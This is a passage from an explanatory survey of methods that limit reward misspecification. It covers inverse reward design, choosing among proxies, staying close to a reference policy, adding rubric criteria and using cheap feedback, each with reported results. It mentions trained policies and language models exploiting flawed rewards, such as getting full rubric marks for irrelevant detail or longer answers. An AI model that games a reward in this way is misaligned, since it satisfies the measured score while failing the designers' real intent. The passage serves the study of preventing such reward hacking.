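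β measures how reliable the designer is, as in Ratner and colleagues' method. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate would look likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high reward.

Suppose each step costs 1 point, and a robot can reach its goal in 4 steps by crossing one square of lava or in 8 by going around it. Training gave no information about lava, so weights of +10, 0 and −10 are equally likely. On average, crossing scores −4 and going around scores −8, so a robot that plans with the average reward drives through the lava. In the worst case, crossing scores −14, so a cautious robot goes around. The cautious robot would also avoid the square if it held treasure instead of lava, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

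Inverse Reward Design tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. In a simple version, the robot had a separate input for lava, and the designer had no chance to check its weight. In another, two sets of sensor readings agreed throughout training but disagreed on lava, which looked like the target in one set. A robot using inverse reward design avoided the lava and was drawn to the deceptive squares less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

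In a harder version, the robot had no lava input, only 50 raw measurements that varied with the terrain. The method did almost as well when the designer fitted the reward directly to these measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. Raw inputs can therefore be useful even if nobody has chosen to score them, since they may show that a situation is unfamiliar.

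Cautious planning worked better when it took the worst case separately at each step rather than over a whole path, because a single sampled reward rarely contains the worst weight for every terrain. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour, for example, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express what the designer wants.

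Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes training more cautious by reducing the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human raters do. In simulated tasks with artificial raters, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method is based on the assumption that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest, so it gives little protection against a feature that all the raters overlook.

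### Asking the designer to choose among proxies

We can infer from a written reward what the designer considers best in the training environment, but little about how they would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who programs an assistant to book flights. She penalises price and layovers, and the assistant picks the right flight in her tests. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant has never wrongly chosen one.

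In their method, she therefore chooses between two proxy rewards, neither of which leads to her ideal flight. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the method infers that she dislikes flying overnight. Such questions can in principle reveal how she ranks all the candidate rewards. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, while asking only for the best one has five possible answers.

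The method selects questions whose answers it can't predict but that Alice could answer confidently if she knew her preferences. Mindermann and colleagues tested it with a simulated designer in flight booking and in a grid world, each with 20 features. After every answer, they measured regret across 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of proxies led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Well-chosen sets of five proxies lowered it much further, and the method often recovered the true reward completely.

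The method also worked when the true reward contained hundreds of products of features, although the questions involved only weighted sums. But questions about the known features can't make up for assuming the wrong form of reward. When the method wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident in the wrong answer and regret stayed high.

The method can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If every flight in Alice's tests left in the daytime, her choices couldn't show that she dislikes overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing training environments that include the missing features. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, combines the questions with cautious planning.

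Comparisons can also narrow down the weights in a rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses up to eight choices from each of 80 evaluators to rule out weights that contradict those choices. If an evaluator prefers an answer that is one point more accurate and one point less concise, accuracy must weigh more than concision. Sometimes no weights fit all of an evaluator's choices, which means that a weighted sum of the listed criteria can't represent that evaluator's judgement.

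### Staying close to a reference policy

All these methods are ways to learn more about the true reward. A designer can also limit how far the trained policy moves from a reference policy whose behaviour is already acceptable. The correlation bound described earlier gives a theoretical reason for doing this, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in five tasks.

They compared two kinds of distance between policies. The first, which developers of language models usually use, measures how differently the policies act in the same situation. The second measures how differently the policies distribute their time over situations and actions. The two distances can differ greatly in long tasks. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose may drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot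 that gives a single answer, the two distances are equivalent.

To estimate the second distance, Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and lowered the reward for behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. In the insulin task, the proxy reward measures cost and the true reward measures health.

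| Task | No limit | Reference policy | Limit on actions (KL) | Limit on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² limit on visits to states and actions worked best in the traffic, insulin and tomato tasks. If regret is measured against the policy trained on the true reward, this limit removed 84% of the reference policy's regret in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task. In the tomato task, the limited policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward hadn't found the best policy. A chatbot scored 16.9 with the χ² limit, 16.8 with the usual KL limit and 9.2 without a limit, while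 the reference policy scored 16.4.

Limiting the policy's distance from the reference helped much less in the pandemic task, where the proxy omits political cost. The best distance measure there, the KL divergence between the states visited, gave a score of −10.2 and removed only 21% of the regret. A limit can prevent a disaster, but it doesn't supply the missing term, and the best policy may be far from the reference.

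These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to find the best penalty strength, which a designer would have to guess. Limits on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than limits on actions, so a bad guess should do less harm.

### Adding criteria as new faults appear

Comparing a policy with a reference can also reveal which features are missing. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. In their example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards answers that mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility still gets full marks, because the rubric's writer had no reason to anticipate that detail.

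During training, one method takes eight pairs of answers to each prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current model and the other from either the initial model or the model at the previous step. A language model lists differences between the answers that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the rubric before the next update. Rubric Dropout makes existing criteria harder to exploit but can't supply a missing one.

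Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in an update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, adding the one with weight 3 halves the bound. But they assume that every criterion in the rubric is correct and has its true weight, and they bound the error in one update, not the regret after training.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on general and expert prompts. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard after training on general prompts, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after training on expert prompts. The last row uses the previous step's model for comparison.

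| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Rubric + fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Rubric + criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Rubric + criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

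Adding criteria drawn from pairs of answers raised all four scores above those from the human-written rubric alone. Adding criteria drawn from single answers lowered two of the four, and GPQA accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. So a longer rubric helped reliably only when the new criteria described real differences between answers. The gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 when adjusted for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers.

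The method misses any fault that both answers share. In principle, comparisons with the initial model should reveal slow changes better, but the two versions performed about equally well in these tests.

### When cheap feedback can replace expert feedback

A designer can sometimes get a little feedback that reflects the true reward and a great deal that doesn't. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical chatbot. An experienced doctor can judge only a few of its answers, while student doctors can judge thousands. Training on both sets of judgments would mostly teach the chatbot to imitate the students.

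Zhu and colleagues prove that the students' feedback can reduce the need for the expert's under four conditions:

- The students and the expert group cases in the same way, so that two patients get the same advice from the students exactly when they get the same advice from the expert.
- The students' range of advice includes everything the expert would recommend, even if they give it to the wrong patients.
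- A small number of variables, D, can describe that range.
- Cases that get similar advice from the students also get fairly similar advice from the expert.

The developer first trains a model on the students' feedback, then freezes it and adds a small adapter trained on the expert's feedback. Suppose the students attribute all recurring morning headaches to stress and recommend painkillers, while the expert orders a blood test. The model has already learned to recognise these cases, so the adapter only has to change the advice. If the students had treated morning headaches like any other headache, the adapter couldn't distinguish the patients who needed the test.

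Without the first stage, the number of expert comparisons in the bound grows roughly as (c/ε) to the power D′. Here ε is the permitted error, c is a constant and D′ is the number of variables in a general description of the prompts. The first stage reduces the exponent to D. If c/ε is 10 in both cases, reducing the exponent from 10 to 3 cuts this factor from ten billion to a thousand. The bounds are too loose to predict real sample sizes, and they assume the first stage has learned the students' behaviour perfectly.

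The conditions are plausible for medical students but not for crowd workers without medical training. Flawed feedback is therefore most useful when raters notice the right features but weigh them wrongly.

### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in what they require the designer, the raters or the data to reveal about a missing feature.

| Method | What it needs to know | When it fails |
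|---|---|---|
| Updating the proxy by sensitivity | How much the feature matters now, compared with the others | The designer hasn't thought of the feature |
| Freezing omitted attributes | How to detect a change in them | The feature changes unnoticed |
| Inverse reward design | Which inputs would differ from those in training | A new danger looks familiar |
| Choosing among proxies | How the designer reacts when the feature varies | The feature never appears in training |
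| Staying close to a reference policy | Only that the reference treats the feature acceptably | Good behaviour is far from the reference |
| Adding criteria from comparisons | How two answers differ on the feature | Both answers share the fault |
| Cheap feedback plus an adapter | Which cases the feature affects | The cheap raters don't distinguish those cases |

Reward repair, described earlier, is a natural choice when a designer can see that something is wrong but can't write the missing term.

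A limit on distance from a reference policy is the easiest protection against missing features that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require a list of them. The designer can then examine how the new policy differs from the reference, add the features that these differences reveal, and loosen the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests making the penalty for distance proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If new features raise r from 0.6 to 0.8, the designer can reduce the penalty by 25%, and if they raise it to 0.95, by about 60%.
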